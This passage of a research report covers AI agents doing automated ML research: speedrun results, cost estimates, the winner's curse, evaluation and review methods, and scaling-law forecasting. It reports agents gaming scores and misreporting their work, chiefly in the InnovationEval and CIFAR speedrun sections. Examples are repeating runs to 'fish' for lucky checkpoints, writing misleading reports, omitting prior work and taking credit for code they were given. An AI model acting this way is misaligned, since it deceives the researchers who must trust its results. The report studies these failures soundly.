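| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The exact ranking means little because two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so the final results also reflect luck and very different amounts of time. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also stayed ahead when the company compared the models at equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

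None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Every component of the winning recipes resembled something already in the literature. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, but they differed in how well they experimented.

Weaker models would drop a whole family of ideas after one disappointing run, or take a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique, row normalization, because of its own scaling bugs. With seed noise of 0.0013, a change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 will look worse than the baseline about 29% of the time if the agent trains once with it and once without. With three runs of each this falls to 17%, and with eight to 6%. Most ideas fail clearly, so running everything eight times would be wasteful. The stronger models tried an idea once, repeated borderline cases on three seeds, and ran all eight only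 when a record looked likely.

The rulebook's estimate of the noise was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent made its own measurement. These runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also found that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even from the same seed, because the chips do not repeat a calculation exactly. That variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes on a shared seed and detect smaller differences with the same number of runs. If the remaining noise were 0.0004, for example, and a seed affected both recipes equally, the agent would need only about a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

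Strong models also treated a negative result as specific to one recipe and retested it when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning an optimizer setting it had already tested under an older recipe. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, which is a way to escape the local optima where hill climbing gets stuck. One late retest gained it 31 steps.

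Several agents tried to save training runs with experiments that used even less compute, such as a simulation of one part of the optimizer. These often improved their understanding, but good results in a simulation did not always carry over to training. For example, Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients that made one of Muon's calculations almost exact. The standard coefficients make it only approximate. When Kimi K3 trained the model with the new coefficients, the loss was 3.289, against 3.287 with the standard ones.

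### Why the success rates differ so much

Prime Intellect reports much weaker results from another speedrun test, Intology's NanoGPT-Bench. Agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s and no internet access, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. This is compatible with Fable 5's 81.7%, since the two percentages measure different things with different models.

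The choice of model alone could produce a difference this large. In the August runs, GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap and Fable 5 closed ten times as much, from the same starting point and under the same rules. Running time also matters, since Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and took another week to double that.

GPT-5.5's results also show the value of outside material. Using Codex in both months, it reduced the step count to 2,950 in May, which would count as closing 49% of the August gap, but only to 3,234 in August. In May it had public submissions to read, another agent's results to build on, two weeks of computing and people to correct it. In August it had none of these, and its best run lasted 1.1 days. The difference in time makes the two results hard to compare, but much of the success in May probably came from the contest's other participants.

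An agent's score also depends on which stretch of human progress it has to repeat. If people made that progress with published methods, those methods may be in the model's training data. In a separate set of runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and listed some that contestants had found after that record. Such a run mainly tests memory, and denying the agent internet access does not remove what it has already learned. Newer models have been trained on more of the contest's history, which may partly explain Fable 5's lead.

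Developers could train their models directly on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does. Disclosure matters more now that the speedrun is used in safety testing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, as one of five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

### What a 1% improvement costs

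An agent that beats a record after thousands of runs may still be poor value for money. METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

Calculating the horizon requires an estimate of what human progress costs. Two prolific contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together improved the training time by 9.8%, or 14 hours per percentage point. An AI model estimated the effort behind every record from its code, which gave 10 hours per percentage point. It had underestimated the contestants' six records, and correcting for this raises the figure to 16. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The true cost could be considerably higher, because these hours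 leave out most of the general reading and thinking. One of the two contestants spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

As Prime Intellect notes, METR then ran six agents on the speedrun, giving each up to five days and $10,000, including chip costs. They started from the March 2026 record, after people had already improved it 77 times. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a 4% improvement. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, giving them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The older models GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero.

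The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120. If it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The pattern of the agents' progress is more informative. Gains came quickly at first and then slowed, as one would expect if agents are good at finding certain kinds of improvement and run out of them. Doubling the spending on such an agent yields less than double the progress.

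The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two newer models' ideas good enough to accept, but described most of the work as adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, most of them new combinations of the same few numbers. It found the maintainer's favourite idea, a faster way of loading the training text, by studying how long each step took.

People and agents also spent money differently. The two contestants had each paid only about $3,000 to $4,000 for compute across all their records, and one said they had been limited by ideas rather than compute. For the agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. Some of this was waste, because each agent always had 32 chips available and little reason to be selective. Still, the agents were already using compute in place of human thought at a scale where a test costs less than a dollar.

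Companies usually combine people and agents, which the expenditure horizon does not measure. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, on a task where anyone can check an improvement by timing the program.

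### A harder task and too few ideas

The speedrun covers only pre-training, and its agents get a precise score within minutes. Post-training gives slower and less reliable feedback. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this harder problem to four agents running Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with four billion parameters, to be good at mathematics, logic, coding, general knowledge, following instructions and carrying out multi-step tasks. They could use public data but no other AI model, and people gave them no research advice.

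In 104 hours the agents raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and Qwen's scored 47.9. These differences are too small to put either model ahead, so the agents had matched the work of a professional team, though not its best work. Qwen's reasoning version of the model scores 80.5 and 63.0 on the two sets. The agents' model was also weaker than the instruction-tuned one at mathematics and logic, and made up for it in the multi-step tasks. Much of the public data came originally from stronger models.

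The agents combined known methods, but they solved real problems in doing so. One agent noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, as it had to in most of the tests. Reinforcement learning did not fix this because the practice answers included some random choice of tokens, so the model seldom repeated itself and was seldom penalised for it. The agent changed the program so that the model always chose the most probable token in a quarter of the practice answers. In a small set of test answers, the number of repetition loops fell from 86 to 18. With this change and a better set of training problems, the score on the full tests rose from 49.7 to 57.3. The other agents copied the fix within hours.

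Testing took most of the money and time, even for a model of only four billion parameters. The work cost about $11,800, of which only 9% went to the agents' own thinking and the rest to chips. A typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, so the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for results and only about 9% working. Infinitely fast agents running the same experiments would have finished less than 10% sooner. Progress also became more expensive. The first $2,400 brought the score to about 60, and the last six points cost roughly $8,000.

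According to Zhou and colleagues, once the agents had good tools for running experiments, their clearest limit was the diversity of their ideas. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of reasoning examples as their main source of data, and it made up 76% to 87% of the public data in each agent's first mixture. They had 447 datasets to choose from, looked at 43 and used 27. No agent compared the collection with another source under equal conditions. By the fourth day, all four were refining and merging versions of a single model, and in the last two days the winning line of models received no new training data.

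One agent saw the problem after 36 hours and trained a new line of models on different data. The new line scored about 55, while the team's best model scored about 62, and the agent gave up on it after one round of experiments. A second alternative ended the same way. The comparison was unfair because four agents had already spent a day and a half refining the best model. Weaker models made a similar mistake in the speedrun, when they judged a new idea before adjusting the rest of the recipe to it.

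The set-up may partly explain the lack of diversity. Four copies of the same model have the same training and tend to make the same choices. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team of different models might converge less. But the 18 models in the speedrun came from many companies, worked separately and still found mostly the same ideas. That suggests a more general tendency, although there may not be many other good ideas to find in the speedrun.

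### Research without a quick score

Hill climbing depends on a score, and many research decisions have none, such as which problem to work on and what a good measurement would be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore tested public models on open-ended tasks as well as on tasks with automatic checks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update. The length of task that models can complete, measured by the time people need for it, has been growing exponentially, and doubled every four months in METR's earlier results.

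The models did worse on tasks that depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments less accurately than people did. In the other, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

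The gap fits Wei's verifier's law. Scoring a speedrun recipe takes minutes, but finding out whether a new research direction was the right choice may take months.

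## How much of a small-scale gain is chance, selection or cheating?

A research agent that runs thousands of small experiments will find apparent improvements even if none of its ideas work. Some runs come out well by luck, and the agent keeps the luckiest. It may also find ways to raise its score without improving the model. So testers need to know whether a gain is real at small scale before they ask whether it will hold at larger scale.

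### The winner's curse

In the speedrun, repeated runs of a single recipe give losses with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, trains once with each, and reports the best result against an accurately measured baseline. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the reported change will look about 0.0033 better than the baseline. Statisticians call this tendency to overestimate the best of many noisy measurements the winner's curse.

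| Worthless changes tried | Apparent gain of the best, one run each | Apparent gain of the best, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0018 |

In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) renamed a variable in the code that trains a small language model, a change that can't affect what the model learns. They then compared single runs of the new version with single runs of the old. The new version did better in 8 of 20 comparisons. A test like this, with no margin for noise, can be expected to accept a worthless change about half the time.

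Most batches of ideas contain some changes that help a little and some that hurt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for this case. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects, *e* the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and *κ* the number of standard deviations by which the best of the batch typically beats the average (2.5 for a batch of 100). If effects and noise are both normally distributed, then on average:

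winner's measured lead over the average change = κ × √(s² + e²)

share of the lead that is real = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the 100 changes have no effect on average and *s* is 0.0005. With one run each, the winner looks 0.0035 better than the baseline, but only about 0.00045 of that (13%) is real. With eight runs each, the winner looks 0.0017 better, and about 0.0009 of that (54%) is real. If the agent instead used the same 800 runs to try 800 changes once each, the winner would look 0.0044 better, but only about 0.0006 of that would be real. When the noise is larger than the differences between ideas, an agent gains more from repeating its tests than from trying more ideas.

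### What it costs to remove the luck

A strict test helps less if an agent can submit any number of recipes. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule lets a worthless recipe through about once in 1,000 attempts, so about ten of 10,000 worthless recipes would pass. If the agent also had ten good recipes and all of them passed, about half of the accepted recipes would be worthless.

One remedy is a stricter test. To bring the chance of any false pass among 10,000 recipes back down to one in 1,000, the chance for each recipe would have to be one in ten million. With the same margin, that takes about 23 runs per recipe instead of eight. This is a modest increase for a test 10,000 times as strict, but the 230,000 runs needed for all the recipes would cost about $800,000 at the $3.50 per run estimated above.

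Limiting submissions takes less compute. If the agent may submit only 20 recipes to the eight-run test, the chance that any worthless one passes is at most 2%. But the agent must choose those 20 using noisy early results, so it will miss some good ideas.

Testing in stages reduces that loss. Suppose the agent runs 100 changes once, gives the best 20 another eight runs each, and then gives the winner eight more. This takes 268 runs, or about $940, while eight runs for every change would cost $2,800. The agent does not use the last eight runs to choose anything, so on average they show the winner's true gain. However, a change that truly lowers the model's loss by 0.002 would make the top 20 only about three times in four, and the top five less than half the time.

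Contests for people use similar rules. According to *modded nanogpt*, the speedrun's main track requires enough run logs to show that a recipe meets the target loss at a significance level of 0.01. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest requires the same significance level and, according to its *record submissions* page, an improvement of at least 0.005 in loss. But as Zanolini and Le point out, speedrun contestants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. A contestant who makes 80 runs and posts only the best eight can pass the significance test with a recipe that misses the target on average.

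Zanolini and Le also simulated a contest with a $20,000 budget and a cheat who submits 100 copies of the current best program. When the organisers paid for the gain shown in the runs that had decided acceptance, the cheat made $16,707. Paying for the gain in fresh runs cut this to $6,172. The cheat still profited because the organisers paid whenever luck made the fresh result positive and took nothing back when it was negative. A fee of $61.78 per submission removed the remaining profit. But the organisers based the fee on an assumed level of noise, and contestants can write noisier programs. A cheat whose programs were twice as noisy as assumed still made $10,036. A company doesn't pay its agents, but counting their repeated attempts against a fixed compute budget could have a similar effect.

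Some automated systems already guard against noise. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on aerospace control problems, measures seed noise before it credits any improvement, then reruns its best result on new seeds. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes nine agents that ran 75 experiments on a small language model and kept seven improvements, each confirmed on more than one seed. Together these reduced the error from 0.995 to 0.978 bits per byte of text. That is about 17 times the measured noise of 0.001, so luck can't explain the total reduction, though it could explain some of the individual improvements. One of the seven lowered the error by only 0.0004, and a second seed adds little evidence for a gain that small.

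### Tests that wear out

Luck can come from the benchmark's questions as well as from seed noise. When an agent selects changes that raise a model's score, it also selects changes that happen to suit those particular questions. On a 16-question benchmark, one lucky answer raises the score by 6.25 percentage points.

Hu and Tang measured this effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of questions. The first rewrite often helped, because the initial instructions were only a sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy on 600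 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

The simplest remedy is a held-out test, a set of questions that the agent never uses to choose between versions. When Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 such questions, the estimates of the gain were correct on average. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small held-out test removes the bias but is still noisy. The test also stops being held out if the agent repeatedly sees the results and adjusts its work to them. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) therefore calls for protecting the final test from repeated use.

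Better measurement doesn't always produce better models. In the same experiments, a larger set of questions led to larger real gains when the task was to classify questions, but not in school mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored highest, possibly because a version that scores well by luck is hard for later versions to beat, which makes the simple rule stricter than it looks. These experiments changed instructions rather than training methods, so the exact numbers may not carry over to pre-training.

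### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, whose results Owen reported in October 2026, required agents to do a whole research project, from the first idea to the write-up. They had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $7,500 at $2.50 per hour.

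Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing method. By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the work that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, though the agent's write-up implied otherwise.

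When their ideas failed, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some of the measurements, while Sol's left them out.

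The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Most of the individual statements were true, but a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Owen leaves open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The distinction makes little practical difference to a company, since someone has to check every result either way.

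Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name, but its write-up did not mention the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still fell short of the original score. Owen concludes that agents have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

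InnovationEval is only one task, and the comparison probably favors the human researchers, because Epoch AI picked a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Other researchers presumably spent similar sums on methods that failed. Agents have also done much better on another task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. The choice of task is less likely to explain the misleading reports, since similar ones appeared in the speedrun.

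During Prime Intellect's two-week experiment, Claude Code said that its rival Codex had never repeated a result on several seeds. When the company objected, Claude Code checked again and found the repeats, which it had missed because Codex named its files differently. A Claude agent that monitored progress also reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached about 2,950. These may have been honest mistakes, but both made Claude Code look better than Codex, and anyone relying on the summaries would have been misled about which recipes worked.

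### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. It is possible whenever a score measures something slightly different from what people want. A more capable or persistent agent may game the score more often, because a search for higher scores finds flaws in the scoring as well as real improvements.

In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the research group Fulcrum reports on agents trying to train a network to recognise small images with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible, on a single chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. By the measurements the agents worked with, Fable 5 improved on it by 22.0%. After Fulcrum removed the changes that broke the spirit of the task and ran the best solution 200 times, the improvement fell to 7.6%, for a time of 1.83 seconds.

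The remaining 7.6% was a genuine advance. Fable 5 trained first on shrunken images, which take less work to process, and later on full-sized ones. This technique is common in other image contests but had not appeared in the public records of this one. The agent had also prepared its training images before the clock started, and paused for 60 untimed seconds to let the chip cool, which made the next run slightly faster. In some runs it repeatedly resubmitted essentially the same program to try to get a faster machine. It called this its "machine-lottery strategy", and one such series lasted about 60 rounds. This is another example of the winner's curse, caused by variation between machines instead of seed noise.

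Fable 5 called only its other improvements "genuine", so it could apparently distinguish them from these tricks. It often used the tricks after it had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving. In one final report, the agent also took credit for parts of the record program that it had been given, and measured its progress from a 12-second starting point that appears nowhere else in the transcript.

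The 200 repeats took under two seconds each, or about six minutes of training in total. People had to do the more laborious work of reading the code and deciding which changes counted. Repeating the runs would not have revealed that images had been prepared in advance, because that trick works in every run.

A second example involves no machine learning. ECDSA.Fail is a public challenge in which people and AI agents improve a circuit for a quantum computer. According to Zanolini and Le, the test inputs depended on the submitted file, which contained a number that had no effect on the circuit. Contestants could change that number to draw new inputs until they got an easy set. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed only that number. The remedy is to choose the inputs after submission, using random numbers that contestants cannot influence.

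### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

If people must check every result, their time limits automated research, so companies would like AI to check results too. The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers judge a paper poorly from its text alone, but much better when they can examine or run the experiments behind it.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) collects several discouraging results. In one study, AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers 82% of the time under the conditions most favorable to the fabricators. Rewording a paper without changing its content also changed the reviewers' scores. In another study, AI auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of automated research. With only the manuscript, their accuracy was 53.7% on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would score 50%. With records of how the agent had done the work, it rose to 81.5%.

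When a manuscript reports one excellent run, readers can't judge how much luck was involved, because they can't tell whether the agent made one run or 500. The experiment records show how many it made, and can also show whether the agent tuned the baseline as carefully as its own method.

Reviewers that run code do better too. *FactReview* (2026) presents a system that checks a paper's claims against its code and earlier literature. The system found 76.4% of the known problems in a set of papers, and 82.1% of those that affected the main claims. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), automated checkers with access to execution logs caught nearly all the failures researchers had planted in experiments, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family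 journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code, and one noted an error that the human reviewers had missed.

Even so, an accuracy of about 80% is too low for a final decision. Suppose an AI auditor judges both sound and faulty results correctly 81.5% of the time, and 100 of 1,000 results are faulty. It will catch about 82 of the faulty results and miss 18. It will also flag about 167 sound results, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false alarms. But checking the 249 flagged results by hand is much less work than checking all 1,000, and for small experiments, reruns can resolve many doubtful cases. Eight new runs in the speedrun cost about $28, probably less than a few minutes of an expert's time.

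Reruns help rule out luck, but other faults need other checks. Google Research's *Science One Framework* audits 75 AI-written papers with four such checks. The audit reruns the code independently and compares the score with the reported one. It inspects the code for tricks that exploit the scoring, looks up every reference, and uses language models to judge whether the code matches the method described. Most of these checks don't depend on a reviewer's overall impression of the paper, which good writing can sway.

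Some developers still rely on people. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, used human experts and an audit of each paper's source files, arguing that current AI reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against trusting one such reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, alone. Human review is also imperfect. The survey of agent swarms notes that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, and that a researcher who tried to rebuild 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone succeeded with 63.5% of them.

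Answers to open-ended questions are the hardest results to check because there is no score to measure again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations" for this purpose. An agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors, who are unusually well qualified to judge because they have already done the research, grade its work. In two such tests, agents had six days, internet access and, according to R&D World, a $3,000 budget for using AI models, plus computing credits. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions.

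## How do researchers predict a large training run from small ones?

Once researchers have confirmed a gain in small models, they fit one curve to the old method's losses and another to the new method's, then extend both curves to estimate the gain at frontier scale.

### Fitting the curve

Researchers begin by choosing a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models of increasing size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the ladder that the AI company Reflection used for Beam, a model with 23.4 billion active parameters. The smaller models have from about 300 million to 6 billion. They all have the same ratio of width to depth and are trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter, so they differ from Beam mainly in size. Compute then grows with the square of model size, so a 6-billion-parameter model trained in the same proportions as Beam would need about a fifteenth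 of its compute. Reflection learned little from models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

The collection of training text has to shrink along with the model. Beam trained on each piece of its text 1.7 times on average. A small model that draws far fewer tokens from the same collection would repeat almost none of it, so its results would not show how much repetition hurts performance. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that ordinary scaling laws predict too low a loss at high compute when training repeats text. Reflection therefore cuts the collection for each rung until the small models repeat it as often as Beam did.

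Each rung then needs good settings, especially a good learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained very small models, with 4 million to 34 million parameters, on many random combinations of settings and fitted a curve to the best results. They could not fit a reliable curve with 4 or 16 combinations per size. With 64, the curve was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a more typical effort, in which researchers varied the learning rate and batch size for every model at each of five compute budgets.

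The usual formula for the curve is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove because text isn't perfectly predictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its height, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), which is 0.89 if α is 0.05. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers find the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the measured losses.

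This formula assumes that researchers split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. A fuller version has a separate term for each:

L(N, D) = E + P ÷ N^p + Q ÷ D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P, Q, p and q are fitted numbers. A fixed compute budget fixes N × D, so a larger model trains on fewer tokens. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, where α = pq ÷ (p + q). If p and q are both 0.3, α is 0.15.

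Companies seldom publish their fitted curves, but Microsoft AI published one for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes the formula as L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C ÷ 10²²)^(−0.177), where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. Increasing compute from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the second term, the reducible part of the loss, from 0.428 to 0.189, and the total loss from 1.124 to 0.885. Microsoft uses its own weighted measure of loss, so these numbers are not comparable with those of other companies.

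Leaving out E makes the forecast much less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to public models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and extended them to 12 billion. Without E, the predicted loss for the largest model was 0.50 too low. On a test of predicting missing words, adding E cut the average error from 22% to 6%.

### Reading off the compute multiplier

Suppose the new method reaches a loss of L with compute C. Solving the old method's formula for compute gives the amount that the old method would need to reach the same loss:

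C_old = ((L − E) ÷ A)^(−1/α)

The compute multiplier is C_old ÷ C, where C is the compute used to get the new result and C_old is the compute the old method would need to match it. On a graph, a horizontal line from the new result meets the old curve at C_old.

A hypothetical baseline with E = 1.8, A = 10 and α = 0.05 has a loss of 2.800 at 10²⁰ FLOP, of which 1.000 is reducible. If a new method gets 2.780 with the same compute, its reducible loss is 2% lower. The baseline would need 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match it, so the multiplier is 1.5. The curve is nearly flat, so even a small reduction in loss requires much more compute.

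Reflection accepts a change only if it improves the multiplier reliably across the rungs without harming stability or benchmark scores. It treats a multiplier within 5% of 1 as noise, so the hypothetical optimizer from the start of this report, with a multiplier of 1.05, would be a borderline case. This rule also rejects small but real gains. Twenty gains of 4% would compound to a factor of 2.2, but each would fail the test on its own.

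If the new method's largest run has a lower loss than any baseline run, nobody has measured how much compute the baseline would need to match it, so the multiplier at that scale depends on a guess. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), a comparison of optimizers, handled such cases by extending a line through the two nearest Adam results.

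If both methods have the same E and the same α, the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives this result for two architectures and points out that the difference between their losses still shrinks towards zero as they scale up. Researchers may therefore have reason to reject an idea if its multiplier shrinks with scale, but not just because the difference in loss does.

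### A gain that disappears

Now suppose that the new method's reducible loss is 2% lower than the baseline's at 10²⁰ FLOP but falls slightly more slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.048 instead of 0.050. E is still 1.8 for both. The ratio of the new reducible loss to the old is then 0.98 × (C ÷ 10²⁰)^0.002. It reaches 1 when C is about 24,000 times 10²⁰, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and above that the baseline has the lower loss.

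| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.800 | 2.780 | 1.50 |
| 10²¹ | 2.691 | 2.677 | 1.37 |
| 10²² | 2.594 | 2.586 | 1.25 |
| 10²³ | 2.508 | 2.503 | 1.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.431 | 2.430 | 1.04 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.403 | 2.403 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.262 | 2.267 | 0.81 |

The curves cross at slightly less compute than Kimi K2 used. In a run the size of Grok 4, shown in the last row, the new method would waste about a fifth of the compute, even though it was 50% ahead in small tests.

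The speed of the decline depends on the ratio of the two exponents. If M₀ is the multiplier at compute C₀, then:

M(C) = M₀ × (C ÷ C₀)^(α_new/α_old − 1)

If the new method's exponent is 4% smaller, its multiplier falls by about 9% with every tenfold increase in compute, whether the exponents are near 0.05 or near Microsoft's 0.177.

A company with good measurements from 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP would see the multiplier fall from 1.50 to 1.14 and could guess how it would change at larger scales. With a smaller range of runs, a very small error can hide the decline. Suppose the company has runs only at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The new method's true loss at 10¹⁸ is 3.022, which makes the multiplier 1.80. If slightly poor settings raise that loss by 0.011, or less than 0.4%, the measured multiplier will be 1.50 at both sizes, and the company would expect a 50% gain at any scale. This mistake is plausible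 because small models are the hardest to tune and a new method usually gets less tuning than an old one.

An error in E can cause the same problem. Between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, overestimating the new method's E by about 0.03 would make its exponent look like 0.050 instead of 0.048. Real estimates of E are often off by more than that. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to separate samples of runs from the same very small models, the curves agreed near the data, but their values of E varied widely.

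The same researchers ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Transformers contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, and these layers can come before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size they tested. When they let each curve have its own E, the extrapolated post-norm curve eventually overtook the pre-norm one, far beyond those sizes, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both curves had the same E. They recommended pre-norm, which most developers had already settled on, partly because it was easier to tune and partly because scaling laws are most reliable near the sizes used to fit them.

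Fitted exponents can also change a lot without making the forecast noticeably worse. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of up to 100 million parameters and got 0.35 for one exponent. Adding models of 190 million parameters changed it to 0.49. The typical error on larger models stayed at 5% to 6% of the loss because changes in the other fitted numbers compensated. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that each number in the formula is right, and a comparison between two methods depends on those numbers.

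Loss curves sometimes converge in practice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, one of which had lower loss at equal compute for most of the run. The other caught up near 10²² FLOP and moved slightly ahead, by a margin too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers had fit their scaling law to runs of at most 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Keeping the settings right as models grow

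Nobody can try hundreds of settings on a frontier model, so researchers have to find good ones using smaller models. They can't simply copy the settings across, because a learning rate that suits a narrow model can make a wide one overshoot. Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. With Adam, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. These moves all reduce the same error, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out. If that layer is twice as wide, the same learning rate changes the unit's output about twice as much.

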